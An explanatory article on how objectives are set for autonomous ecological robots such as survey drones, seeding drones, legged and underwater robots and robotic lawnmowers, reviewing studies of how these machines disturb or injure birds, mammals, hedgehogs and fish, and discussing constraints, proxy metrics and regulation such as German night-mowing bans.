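# How to set goals for autonomous ecological robots without harming wildlife

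## What are autonomous ecological robots, and how are they told what to do?

An ecological robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts with some independence in order to study, restore or manage a living environment. Examples include drones that film herds or scatter seed, legged machines that photograph plants on mountainsides, and underwater vehicles that survey reefs or kill pests on them. Swana, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Assertions in ethics of environmental robotics*, also list chemical spill clean-up, pollination and the surveillance of places where people and animals come into conflict. Somebody has to give the robot an objective, which specifies which outcomes it should prefer. The objective can be a mission plan, a formula, a set of limits or a sentence in English.

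Robots act independently, unlike machines that only look like them. Macleod, Reason and colleagues (2025), in *'Bots on the Ground vs Boots on the Ground*, require that a robot move or handle things, perceive its surroundings and carry its own computer, and they treat the ability to react to what its sensors detect as critical. A remotely controlled drone lacks that ability because a person does the reacting. An automaton that repeats one task regardless of what changes around it also lacks it. In practice the distinction is not always clear, because many robots can work either under remote control or on their own.

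### Five machines and a way of sorting them

The survey drone is the most familiar autonomous ecological robot. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for filming herds of zebra, giraffe and wild horses in open country. One computer-vision model finds each animal in the video, a second classifies what the animal is doing, and the drone follows the centre of the group.

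In Argentina's Gran Chaco, a heavily deforested region, the conservation charity The Nature Conservancy and a startup called ReForest Latam are using a seeding drone to drop biodegradable capsules of native tree seed over 13 hectares of degraded farmland (Martinez, 2026, *Reforesting the Gran Chaco with Drones*).

*CORAL* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small underwater vehicle called a BlueROV to find and survey clusters of oysters. The team has run it in simulated reefs and in a pool, but not yet at sea.

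ANYmal C is a four-legged land robot that weighs 50 kilograms. In *Botany Meets Robotics in Alpine Scree Monitoring* (2025), De Benedittis, Di Lorenzo and colleagues report taking it to slopes of loose rock in Italy's Stelvio National Park in July 2022 and July 2023, where it photographed the plants that botanists use as indicators of the habitat's condition.

Roboticists at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built the fifth machine, COTSbot, to hunt and kill the crown-of-thorns starfish, which eats coral, on the Great Barrier Reef. QUT's *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species* describes a vehicle that can search for up to eight hours and deliver more than 200 lethal injections of bile salts. Because the starfish is an animal too, the purpose of such a robot itself raises a dispute about whose interests count.

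The philosophers van Wynsberghe and Donhauser proposed the usual way of classifying these machines in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* (2017). *Robots-in-ecology* are robots used for environmental research, including general-purpose machines such as an ordinary camera drone. *Robots-for-ecology* are a subclass of these, designed or retooled for a particular research task, such as Treebot, a small machine that climbs trees to inspect them. *Ecobots*, such as COTSbot, play a role in the ecosystem itself, for instance by standing in for a predator or removing a pollutant. The categories overlap, since a tree-climbing research robot becomes an ecobot once somebody uses it to remove pests. The classification even includes hybrid poplars bred to clean contaminated water, which most engineers would not call robots.

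Under this scheme, ANYmal C on its scree slope is a robot-in-ecology and the seeding drone is an ecobot. The difference affects how to write their objectives. A survey robot is meant to collect information, so any change it makes to the animals around it is unwanted, and "leave everything as you found it" is at least a coherent instruction. Because an ecobot is meant to change the place where it works, its objective has to distinguish the changes its makers want from all the others it could cause.

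### How much the machine decides in 2026

Most of the autonomy in use today is in movement, while people still choose the place, season and purpose. In the Gran Chaco, people mark out the areas, match tree species to each site and pick a weather window just before rain. The drone then flies and releases capsules within those limits. On the Alpine scree, botanists chose dates when the plants would be in full bloom. An operator piloted ANYmal C from the nearest road to each plot and ran a mapping pass of about a minute, after which the robot surveyed the plot alone. Software later identified the plants from the stored images.

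People often steer the robot themselves when it works close to animals or fragile structures. Kline and colleagues note that wildlife flights are harder to automate than mapping flights, because how close a drone can come depends on the herd's past contact with people, the presence of young, the time of day and other factors. Their system is "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the machine runs by default and a person intervenes when necessary, whereas a "human-in-the-loop" pilot flies throughout. Their operator keeps full control and sets how alert the herd must be before the software raises an alarm. *Characterizing Wildlife Response to Biomimetic and Conventional Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports a more cautious approach, in which people drove both robots by remote control at a reef in the US Virgin Islands in November 2024, partly to keep them from hitting the coral. One robot could hold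 its altitude above the seabed but did nothing else autonomously.

Terrain also limits ground robots. Macleod and colleagues judge that ground robots for ecological monitoring are still at a very early stage, and *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) identifies dense undergrowth as the main remaining obstacle to autonomous walking in forests.

A few machines do make choices about living things. *AI-driven Dispensing of Coral Reseeding Devices for Broad-scale Restoration* (Raine, Olivastri and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-and-computer unit mounted on a boat. As the boat moves at about one metre per second, the software classifies the seabed and decides whether to release a ceramic device holding young corals. Trained ecologists otherwise make that judgement, in the water or from a video feed. Another such machine is COTSbot. During its trials on the reef,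 QUT's roboticists verified every identification before the robot could inject. But QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans* describes this class of vehicle as running missions with minimal human interaction after launch, so the design does not depend on that check.

### Four ways of giving an objective

ANYmal C surveys by following a **fixed mission plan**. It visits a grid of points one metre apart in a serpentine order, pausing at each to take pictures, and then returns to the start. The engineers made all the trade-offs beforehand. They chose the spacing, for example, as a compromise between image overlap and mission length, since closer points would have increased both. This makes the robot's behaviour easy to predict, but the robot won't adjust for a bird sitting on a waypoint unless someone planned for birds.

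The designer can write **a cost function**, a formula that assigns a cost to each possible movement, and the controller looks for the movement with the lowest cost. The controller in Wu and colleagues' oyster vehicle generates many candidate sequences of commands and uses a model of the vehicle's dynamics to predict where each would lead. It adds cost for poor progress towards the target, closeness to obstacles and jerky motion, then averages the lowest-cost collision-free candidates into the command it sends to the thrusters. The map used in these calculations sorts what the camera records into oysters, obstacles and free space. A fish would therefore enter the map, if at all, as an obstacle, like a rock. The vehicle would steer round it, but the cost function would not penalise the vehicle for scaring it away.

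**A reward function that the robot learns from.** In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error against a score. The *state* is the information about the current situation on which a decision can depend. An *action* is something the robot can do next. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state, and a *reward* is the number that scores the outcome. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward on average:

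π* = arg max over π of E[ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

In this line, s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward function, π is a policy, E is the average over many runs, and π* is the best policy.

*KC-BFPRL* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete ecological example, a fleet of drones that reseeds degraded grassland, tested so far only in computer experiments. The state contains the drone's remaining seed and battery charge, the regions it has visited, the area still open to seeding, and the position and degradation level of each region. An action specifies which region to visit next and how many small circles of ground to seed there. The reward for each circle is 1 + (l − 0.3), where l is the severity of degradation on a scale from 0 to 1. The fleet seeds only land with a severity between 0.3 and 0.8, on the grounds that better land recovers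 by itself and worse land is too degraded for drone seeding to help. A circle on the worst eligible land is therefore worth 1.5 points, and one on the best is worth 1.

This scheme leaves animals out of both the state and the reward. The policy cannot respond to nests because they are not in the state. Even if they were, the reward would not train it to respond, because they are missing from the reward too. A robot can therefore detect animals without having been set any goal of leaving them undisturbed. The prototype in *Autonomous UAV Navigation for Individual Wildlife Re-Identification* (2026) detects zebras, works out which way they are facing and approaches to get a picture good enough to tell individuals apart, but its developers list limits on disturbance among the things they still have to add.

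The upper layer of Wu and colleagues' system is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text. Its written prompt contains three rules for choosing the next oyster cluster: avoid places near the vehicle's track, prefer clusters beside unexplored areas, and follow the line along which the clusters lie. The model replies with the number of a labelled cluster. A separate geometric check rejects any target that lies behind the vehicle or too far off the line, and sends the reason back to the model so it can choose again.

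Instructions in words are convenient because an ecologist could add "keep away from seals" without writing any mathematics, but they leave the model to decide how far "away" is. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026), Celi, Zacchini and Ferri of a NATO marine research centre consider current language models too unpredictable to control underwater vehicles directly. They would use the models to interpret logs, explain faults and compare options, and leave final decisions to the operator and validated planning software. By contrast, Wu and colleagues let the model pick the destination without an operator's approval.

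Wording can also affect an objective earlier, when training images are labelled. Raine and colleagues offer three labelling methods, one of which is a prompt that asks ChatGPT to sort pictures of seabed into coral, solid rock and everything else, and to use the last category only when "absolutely certain". A classifier trained on those labels then helps to determine where corals go, so that phrase changes which seabed counts as suitable.

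Robots often combine several of these forms. ANYmal C followed a fixed plan across the plot and used a controller trained with reinforcement learning to stay upright on moving stones.

### Limits, penalties and proxies

A *hard constraint* is a limit the robot may not cross, however much it would gain by doing so. For example, a drone may be banned from flying below 50 metres over a seabird colony, even if pictures from that height are poor. A *soft penalty* is a deduction from the robot's score, which the robot may accept if it gains enough on its task. A drone that loses ten points for each bird it scares into flight will still scare one if doing so earns it eleven points.

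Jiao and colleagues protect the drone's battery with both a hard constraint and a penalty. Before the policy picks an action, a filter removes every option that would leave the drone without enough charge to fly home. The reward function also subtracts a penalty, proportional to the length of the whole route, if a drone uses too much energy. With the penalty alone, the policy would let drones run out of power over the grassland if a designer set the reward for seeded ground high enough. Designers face the same choice when protecting animals or anything else, and using a penalty requires somebody to decide how heavily to weigh the harm against the robot's other goals.

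A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want. The grassland reward is a proxy metric because it counts a circle of ground as restored as soon as the drone has dropped seed on it, whether or not grass ever grows there. The number of trees planted is another. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. For example, a seeding fleet rewarded for each hectare it seeds may come to favour ground it can seed quickly rather than ground where seedlings survive.

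A *side effect* is a change the robot causes that its task did not call for, such as when a seeding drone drives a lark off her eggs. Side effects are hard to deal with in advance because no one can list them all. The designer of the grassland fleet could add a term for larks, but that term would not cover hares.

### Who can object

Designers seldom get an objective right at the first attempt, and the common ways of correcting it rely on the people it affects. People choose the better of two examples of a system's behaviour, and software adjusts the reward function to fit their choices. They can also complain, which leads an engineer to rewrite the rule. If these corrections fail, someone can switch the machine off.

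A nesting bird can do none of these things, and neither can any other *non-human stakeholder*, meaning an animal, population or ecosystem that the robot's actions can make better or worse off (people dispute which of these count morally). A plover on her eggs cannot compare two survey flights and report which was worse, and she cannot ground the drone. She can fly away, but that corrects the robot only if someone has equipped it to detect her departure and has written an objective that counts the departure as a loss.

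A human operator can object on the bird's behalf, but only if they see the problem and can act in time. Kline and colleagues point out that one pilot cannot fly a drone safely and watch every animal in a herd. Under water, Celi and colleagues describe low-bandwidth links, delayed or missing measurements, and few chances to intervene once a mission has begun. More autonomy tends to reduce supervision further, sometimes intentionally. De Benedittis and colleagues say one reason to let ANYmal C survey alone is that the botanist can do other work, but this also means the botanist isn't watching for ground-nesting birds.

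## What do drones do to wildlife?

Some animals stop feeding to watch a drone, while others walk away, fly off or attack it. How often this happens depends heavily on the species and on how close the drone comes. Researchers have studied birds more than other animals, and they usually record only visible reactions. Human pilots flew the drones in the main experiments, so the results describe how animals react to the drone itself, whether a person or software is steering it.

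### Seven species in the Wadden Sea

*Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* (Velilla, Hijner and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in the Dutch Wadden Sea, a coastal wetland of mudflats and salt marshes. In May and June 2021, before the eggs hatched, the team flew a 0.6-kilogram consumer drone and a professional drone of about 4 kilograms at ten colonies of seven species (two terns, three gulls, a spoonbill and a cormorant). The drones approached each colony horizontally at 5 metres per second, at heights from 5 to 50 metres in random order.

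Birds in a colony take off and land all day, even when nothing alarms them. To measure this normal activity, the team first watched the colonies for four to eight hours, recording every five minutes what share of the birds was in the air with no predator or person nearby. The averages ranged from 1.1% to 8.8%, so the team counted a drone flight as a *disturbance* if more than 10% of the birds were airborne as the drone approached.

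By this definition, 111 of 1,492 flights (7.4%) caused a disturbance, usually with between 10% and 50% of the colony in the air. Species that share a site have identical flight counts, so the total seems to count a flight over a mixed colony once for each species. The average understates the risk to the most easily disturbed birds. After a disturbance, the pilots flew higher and returned to the original height only if the higher flights caused no disturbance, so they made fewer low flights over the terns than over the spoonbills. Flights at 20 metres disturbed the Sandwich terns every time, and the team could not fly lower over them.

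The team also measured *flight initiation distance*, the distance between an animal and an approaching threat at the moment the animal flees. Because they could not locate every bird, they measured from the drone to the nearest edge of the colony. If h is the horizontal distance and a is the drone's height, the straight-line distance d is:

d = √(h² + a²)

| Species | Flights that caused a disturbance | Average d | Greatest d | Recommended horizontal distance |
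|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tern | 16.1% | 68 m | 173 m | 170 m |
| Sandwich tern | 16.9% | 78 m | 158 m | 160 m |
| Black-headed gull | 5.6% | 26 m | 126 m | 110 m |
| Herring and lesser black-backed gulls | 12.1% | 25 m | 67 m | 50 m |
| Great cormorant | 0.5% (one flight) | 6 m | 6 m | 50 m |
| Eurasian spoonbill | 0% | – | – | 50 m |

These are the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives larger distances for Sandwich terns and black-headed gulls.

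Velilla and colleagues recommend flying at least 50 metres up as well as keeping the horizontal distances in the table. Disturbance generally became rarer as height increased, but a drone at 50 metres could still make a colony take flight well before it arrived overhead. Common terns took off when the drone was as far as 173 metres away in a straight line, but no common tern colony reacted at a horizontal distance of more than 165 metres. Both figures can be true only if the drone was at 50 metres, the greatest height tested. The same reasoning applies to the Sandwich terns and black-headed gulls.

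The recommended distances also leave some risk. One group of black-headed gulls took off when the drone was 116 metres away horizontally, although the recommended distance for that species is 110 metres. An engineer who programs that distance into a robot as a hard constraint should expect it to prevent most disturbances of this kind, but not all. For cormorants and spoonbills, the team would allow flights as low as 10 metres where necessary, although a bird that doesn't move away may still have a raised heart rate.

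### What the reviews add

Mulero-Pázmány, Jenni-Eiermann and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aircraft systems as a new source of disturbance for wildlife*, searched the literature up to the end of 2015 and found only 36 publications that stated whether small drones had affected the animals below. They added 17 field campaigns of their own. Drones that flew straight at animals tended to cause more reactions than drones that swept back and forth at a constant height in a "lawn-mower" pattern. The statistical support for this was modest, and some of the difference may be due to height, because the direct approaches were usually lower as well. Animals outside the breeding season fled at greater distances than breeding ones.

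By 2025 there were enough studies of birds alone for a much larger analysis. Brisson-Curadeau, Lacombe and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of drones on birds*, reviewed 149 of them, taking account of how closely the species are related. Four factors strongly influenced whether birds took flight: the drone's distance, its speed, the birds' breeding status and their body size. According to Mongabay's *Bird watching with drones might want to watch your distance study says* (2024), the analysis translates into these minimum distances:

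- 30 metres for large breeding birds such as penguins and pelicans
- 50 metres for medium-sized birds such as gulls, ducks and herons
- 70 metres for small birds such as terns, shorebirds and songbirds

The figure for terns is close to the average distance at which the Wadden Sea terns took off, so a drone that kept to it would have disturbed many of those colonies.

Faster drones caused stronger reactions, probably because predators attack at speed. Most of the faster drones were fixed-wing models, which cannot hover. But speed may matter less among slower drones. *Response of colonial Peruvian guano birds to flying UAVs* reports that neither horizontal speed nor speed of descent had a significant effect on cormorants, pelicans and boobies.

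Birds with eggs or chicks are less likely to flee from drones, apparently because they are protecting their young. If a robot's objective counts only take-offs, it will assign a low penalty to flights over nesting birds, even though those birds have the most to lose. Meredith Palmer, a conservation scientist who was not involved in the study, told Mongabay that she would expect these birds to be under great stress.

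Cantu de Leija, Mirzadi and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of disturbance caused by drones on nesting birds*, looked only at birds on nests and only at multirotor drones, the kind that can hover. They combined 31 results from 17 studies, covering 40,135 birds, and counted a bird as disturbed if it moved off its nest. Their measure is the log-odds of leaving:

log-odds = ln(birds that left ÷ birds that stayed)

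Overall, about 18 in 100 birds left, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 44 (a value of −1.54, where zero means that as many birds left as stayed). When drones flew at or below 50 metres, about a third of the birds left (−0.73), and the interval extended above half. Far fewer birds left when drones flew above 50 metres.

Results clearly below zero are described as showing no strong evidence of disturbance. This means that fewer than half of the birds left, not that they all stayed. Nest type explained about 25% of the variation between results, and flight height only 13%. Birds that nest alone above the ground reacted much more than birds in ground colonies, so a height limit developed over a gull colony may be wrong for a hawk nesting in a tree.

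### One nervous species can move the whole flock

*Using Drones to Survey Shorebirds* (Wilson, Amano and Fuller, 2022) reports that migratory shorebird populations in Moreton Bay, on Australia's east coast, have fallen by up to 79%, and that surveyors struggle to reach the huge tidal flats where the birds live. Drones seem suited to this problem. Before recommending drones, the team tested how they would affect the birds.

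*Drone-induced flight initiation distances for shorebirds in mixed-species flocks* reports an experiment in which researchers flew drones horizontally towards resting flocks 240 times, at various heights, outside the breeding season. For most of the 12 species measured, the chance of taking flight was below 20% when the drone stayed more than 60 metres up. The exception was the critically endangered eastern curlew, which fled at every height tested, up to the legal limit of 120 metres for recreational drones. The researchers say in The Conversation that even a tiny drone at that height made curlews take flight. They advise keeping drones at least 250 metres from curlews.

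When the curlews left, other species often followed. Wilson told Ky Free Press (*Drones a threat to critically endangered Aussie bird*) that 100 curlews can cause a flock of 3,000 shorebirds to take off, and that buffer distances set separately for each species don't account for this.

Large flocks are also more likely to contain a bird that takes fright early. The British Trust for Ornithology flew a drone towards waterbirds on coasts, fresh water and farmland in the UK. Its paper *Behavioural responses of non-breeding waterbirds to drone approach* reports that larger flocks were more likely to take flight and did so at greater distances, and that once one bird had reacted the rest nearly always followed. For illustration, if each bird independently had a 1% chance of taking fright at a certain distance, the chance that at least one bird in a flock of n would do so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is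 about 10% for ten birds and 95% for 300.

So a robot's distance limit has to suit the most sensitive species likely to be present, whichever species the robot has come to count.

### Mammals and marine animals

The evidence on mammals is thinner and more scattered. *Impact of Drone Disturbances on Wildlife* (Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues, 2025) reviews it along with work on birds and marine animals. Many mammals first become *vigilant*, watching for danger, often with a raised head, instead of feeding or resting. Grey kangaroos in urban areas often became vigilant but seldom fled unless the drone was at 30 metres or lower. In African reserves, elephants grew more vigilant when a drone came within 50 metres, and giraffes when one came within 80 metres.

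Sound seems to matter more for some mammals than for most birds. White rhinos could perceive a drone up to 100 metres overhead and reacted to its noise alone. Asian elephants, which hear low-frequency sound well, became disturbed at an average drone height of 109 metres. One research group compared the noise of seven drone models with the hearing of 20 mammal species, and *Impact of Drone Disturbances on Wildlife* lists the resulting recommended heights as 35 to 120 metres, depending on the species. Such calculations predict what an animal can hear, so they can suggest a starting height for an untested species, but they don't predict how it will react.

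The results at sea are mixed. Raincoast's *Fly with care* (2023) describes an analysis of 143 drone flights made over 27 days to study beluga whales. Afridi and colleagues report that the belugas took evasive action when drones flew low, that larger groups were more likely to do so, and that the study recommends staying above 30 metres. Harbour and grey seals resting out of the water became more vigilant when drones flew below 30 metres, and some moved away. One study found that bottlenose dolphins reacted more when drones flew below 30 metres and when they hovered for longer, but another found no significant change in diving or swimming speed as a drone descended from 70 metres to 5. Estuary stingrays did not change their behaviour with a drone 5 metres overhead.

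Most of this work used one drone at a time, but fleets are becoming more common. *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise* (Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues, 2026) compared flights of one and two drones over plains zebras at Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya. An observer scored each group's reaction from 0 for undisturbed to 5 for panicked flight. The average was about 1.3 over eight flights with one drone and 3.9 over five flights with two. In some trials a single panicking zebra set off the herd, and in others gazelles reacted first and the zebras followed. With two drones, reactions stayed strong at 60 metres and above.

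The experiment is too small to set a limit. It involved only four main groups of animals, and the two-drone flights lasted about twice as long as the one-drone flights and were flown at different heights. But it gives fleet designers a reason not to assume that a distance tested with one drone will be safe for several.

Even a single drone may have to fly closer to animals than usual to do its task. *kabr-tools* (2025), which describes a system for studying animal behaviour from drone video, sets a flying height of 40 to 50 metres. Drones usually survey wildlife from 70 to 100 metres, but video from that height would not show individual behaviour clearly enough. The pilots compensated by hovering for five minutes before the approach and pausing whenever the animals looked agitated.

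### Compared with what?

Survey drones often replace people on foot or in helicopters, who also disturb animals. Brisson-Curadeau and colleagues note that many studies report less disturbance from drones than from either. Cantu de Leija and colleagues describe a census of common terns that took 12 people four hours on the ground. Two people with a drone did it in about 90 minutes, and their count was more than 93% of the ground count. People on foot may also leave trails that lead predators to nests. Crewed survey flights are the leading cause of death at work among wildlife biologists.

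Comparing a drone with the traditional method can change how harmful the drone seems. Common redshanks reacted most strongly in the nesting-bird analysis, with log-odds of 5.98, which implies that almost every bird left. Yet the study of these redshanks concluded that the drone had disturbed them less than the traditional method did.

Some evidence is less favourable to drones. *Escape responses of terrestrial and aquatic birds to drones* (2020), an Australian study, recommends keeping drones at least 100 metres from birds and warns that drones may need to stay farther away than walkers. This is compatible with the tern and redshank results, because a passing drone may disturb birds more than a person passing at a distance but much less than a person walking through a colony to count nests.

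The designer therefore has to choose a *baseline*, the state of the world against which to measure the robot's impact. Almost any low flight is harmful compared with leaving the colony undisturbed, but the same flight may be an improvement over sending in a dozen people on foot, provided those people then stay away. Drones also make repeat visits easy, so a colony that people used to walk through once a year may gain little if a drone now comes every week.

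### Why a published distance may not hold elsewhere

Researchers define disturbance differently, and the definition can greatly change the result. *Drones, automatic counting tools, and artificial neural networks in wildlife population censusing* reports 343 cases in which birds encountered a drone. The birds reacted in 52.8% of these cases, but the figure falls to 15.2% when counting only serious reactions, in which the birds left the area or attacked the drone.

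Two of the main sources on birds appear to conflict because of a similar difference in how they measure disturbance. Cantu de Leija and colleagues found no evidence of disturbance in ground colonies at any height, whereas Velilla and colleagues found that Wadden Sea terns, which nest in such colonies, flew up during about one drone flight in six. If a drone flight put 30% of a colony in the air, Velilla and colleagues would record a disturbance, because their threshold is 10%. In Cantu de Leija and colleagues' nesting-bird analysis, the same event gives log-odds of −0.85, which counts towards the finding of no disturbance.

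Results varied from place to place even when the same team used the same definition of disturbance. In the Wadden Sea experiment, 5.8% of flights disturbed common terns at a colony on Texel, compared with 29.8% on the more remote island of Griend. Velilla and colleagues suggest that birds near roads and houses may be more used to people. Such *habituation*, a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, can make drone flights look safer at one site than at another. The Kenyan zebras live among safari vehicles and under regular air traffic, and other teams may have flown drones over them in the days before the trials. How much this affected their reactions is unknown.

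A species' reaction to drones also can't be reliably predicted from its relatives. Great cormorants in the Wadden Sea hardly ever took off, but Velilla and colleagues cite a study of sub-Antarctic seabirds in which imperial cormorants were among the most sensitive species. That study also counted looking at the drone as a reaction, so the difference may come partly from the birds and partly from how a reaction was defined.

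It is also unclear how much the type of drone matters. One of the two drone models tested in the Wadden Sea weighed about six times as much as the other, but their effects were similar. In Moreton Bay, larger or noisier drones caused more disturbance. Velilla and colleagues tested no fixed-wing models, and Cantu de Leija and colleagues excluded them. A fully loaded seeding drone would probably be heavier and louder than the camera drones used in most of these experiments, so its makers cannot simply use the distances from those experiments.

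General rules hide such differences. Victoria H.M. (2026) reports in *Los drones también pueden espantar aquello que intentan proteger* that the Spanish bird charity SEO/BirdLife advises against flying below 20 metres, the height at which every flight disturbed the Sandwich terns. European drone law adds little guidance because it mainly protects people and other aircraft.

The Moreton Bay team advises researchers to look for alternatives to drones wherever nobody has measured how the local species react. Velilla and colleagues recommend ending a drone flight if more than 10% of a colony takes off, and letting the birds recover before trying again.

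## What do robots on the ground and under water do to wildlife?

Most of the harm measured in the drone experiments was fright. A robot on the ground can also run an animal over, and researchers have tested that danger most thoroughly with robotic lawnmowers. These machines move by themselves through places where wild animals live, with blades turning close to the ground. Some owners run them at night, when hedgehogs are active, and the European hedgehog is declining in several western European countries.

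### Mowers and hedgehogs

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, ran 19 models of mower into dead hedgehogs. The animals had died in Danish rescue centres, mostly of infections, and weighed 250 to 600 grams, like young hedgehogs that have recently become independent. The team laid a hedgehog on a coconut mat, usually three metres ahead of the mower so that the blades would reach full speed, and repeated the run with the animal in six positions. They scored each run from 0 to 4:

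- **0:** the mower senses the hedgehog from a distance and turns away without touching it
- **1:** the mower nudges the hedgehog lightly, then turns away
- **2:** the mower flips the hedgehog or partly lifts it, then turns away
- **3:** the mower fails to detect the hedgehog and drives over it, but does not injure it
- **4:** the mower injures the hedgehog

Only one run scored 0, and it scored 3 when the team repeated it. They suspect that in the first run the mower had reacted to something larger in the background, such as a camera. In every other run where a mower detected the hedgehog, it did so by touching it. Some models then cut the carcass, while four caused little or no injury. An earlier test of 18 models, *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, also found that mowers had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and that none detected the smallest hedgehogs, those still dependent on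 their mothers.

Larger hedgehogs were less likely to be hurt, and height predicted injury better than weight or girth did. The risk rose with height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell.

The team found no clear effect of any technical feature, although seven of the 19 models had ultrasonic sensors or radar. Seventeen had pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, so such blades do not prevent injury by themselves. None of the models had a camera. The team made only about ten runs per model, typically with a single carcass, which is too few to rank the models reliably. Two mower manufacturers, Husqvarna and STIHL, helped to fund the work, and most tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* states that the funders had no role in the study's design, analysis or publication.

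Nobody knows how many hedgehogs robotic mowers injure. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) covers 370 reports of hedgehogs with cuts, mostly from rescue centres. At least 175 of the animals (47%) died or had to be put down, and the fate of another 75 was unknown. About 60% had wounds more than 12 hours old when found. String trimmers and other garden tools also cut hedgehogs. Berger reasoned that if robotic mowers were the main cause, fresh injuries should be especially common on Sundays, when German noise rules forbid the other machines. Sunday numbers were fairly high, but the differences between days were small enough to be due to chance. The link to robotic mowers is plausible but unproven, and the effect on the hedgehog population is unknown.

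### A crash test for mowers

To design a realistic safety test for mowers, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) needed to know how live hedgehogs react to them. In *Facing Danger*, they drove a mower without blades towards 50 rehabilitated hedgehogs and stopped it half a metre away (one metre for the first ten). Some ran off, some stood rigid and partly curled up, and some sniffed at the machine. The most common posture was upright with the snout tucked in, but the team had placed the hedgehogs in that posture at the start, so some of them may not have moved yet.

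The hedgehogs were more cautious at their second encounter with a mower. Rasmussen suggests an animal that survives one mower may avoid the next. But the second run immediately followed the first, so the experiment cannot show whether the caution lasts even until the next night.

The proposed test uses two dummies, one representing a young hedgehog (under 400 grams and 7 centimetres tall) and one an adult (over 600 grams and at least 10 centimetres tall). The mower approaches each dummy 60 times, 20 times in each of three positions. Rasmussen and colleagues chose 60 because, in simulations, estimates of a mower's injury rate improved much more slowly after about 50 runs. A mower fails if it causes a single injury, and it cannot be labelled safe for hedgehogs if it drives over a dummy even once, whether or not it causes harm.

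The test is thus a hard constraint, since one bad run out of 120 is enough to fail a mower. It still leaves some risk. If a mower had a 1% chance of injuring the dummy in each run, independently of the others, its chance of completing all 120 runs without an injury would be 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. The test also has no dummy for dependent young, which none of the mowers in the earlier experiment could detect. And a mower that detects hedgehogs by knocking them over can still get the label, although the researchers want mowers to detect them without contact.

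The University of Oxford's *Researchers develop hedgehog safety test for robotic lawnmowers* describes the first dummies, which the team 3D-printed in a soft, rubbery plastic. The researchers intend to publish the design so that manufacturers can print their own. They also warn that an unrealistic dummy could lead manufacturers to make changes that harm real hedgehogs. This is Goodhart's law again, because a company whose mower must pass the test has a reason to make it good at detecting dummies. For example, camera software could learn to recognise the plastic shape and still miss a hedgehog half hidden under leaves. A mower could also fail the test even though it detects live hedgehogs well. TechRadar's *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* reports on a new type of sensor, and if such a sensor relies on body heat, it would miss an unheated dummy.

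The test is not yet part of any official approval in Germany. In May 2026, Green members of the German parliament proposed a package of measures on mowers in *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026). They noted that Germany still has no standardised test, and that none of five models tested there in 2025 avoided hedgehogs reliably. They also reported that newer models have improved substantially, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors, so the 2023 results probably understate what the best current mowers can do. They want certification to become a condition of sale by 2030, preferably through a change to the European mower standard, EN 50636-2-107. German projects are developing dummies and other foundations for a test, and will continue until 2027.

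### Night bans

Many German towns have banned robotic mowing at night, which protects hedgehogs without requiring the mower to detect them. Cologne introduced the first ban in October 2024, and Stadt Braunschweig lists Leipzig, Dortmund, Düsseldorf and many others that have followed. Fines can reach 25,000 euros, or 50,000 if the mower injures or kills a hedgehog. ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reported in August on further bans by towns and districts in Hesse.

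There is less agreement at higher levels of government. According to Stadt Karlsruhe, Germany's current federal government has not pursued an earlier draft law against mowing in the dark, although the national association of cities has supported a ban since January 2026. In Switzerland, the government of the canton of Bern rejected a ban on mowing at night in November 2026 and prefers public education and more natural gardens, but the cantonal parliament has yet to decide (Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026)).

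How a ban on night mowing sets its hours affects how well it works. In Mainz, robotic mowers must stop from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise, according to the City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026). An order from Stadt Erlangen forbids mowing between 7 p.m. and 8 a.m. Fixed hours are easier to remember and to program, but in late October the sun sets in Erlangen well before 7 p.m., so a mower could legally run in the dark.

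Compliance is hard to check. Cologne's conservation authority has received no reports of violations, which could mean that owners obey the ban or that nobody is monitoring it. Ebner and colleagues consider local enforcement impractical and want manufacturers to build the limit into the software, so that from 2027 new mowers could not run at night. Many current models could already apply such a limit, because they measure brightness or can retrieve the time of sunset.

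A night ban does not protect animals that are on the lawn during the day. *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (PUBLICUS, 2026) argues that robotic mowing is already illegal at any hour under German conservation and animal welfare law, because the machines continually kill amphibians and insects as well as hedgehogs. This is one legal author's position, and towns such as Mainz expressly allow mowing by day.

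### Do fish hide from a passing robot?

Research on small underwater vehicles has concentrated on how fish behave around them, because the vehicles have no blades aimed at the ground. Researchers study this out of concern for the fish and because a survey robot will count too few fish if they hide when it arrives.

Cai, Jezequel and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Minimizing Disturbance of Marine Animals to Underwater Vehicles*, placed fixed cameras beside coral heads in the US Virgin Islands and drove a thruster-powered vehicle called CUREE over the coral. In the video frame taken when the vehicle was closest, they measured how far each fish was from the centre of the coral. They compared these distances with those in frames taken while the vehicle waited about 4 metres away for at least a minute. The analysis covered 46 passes at three reefs. At all three, fish were closer to the coral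 on average when the vehicle passed.

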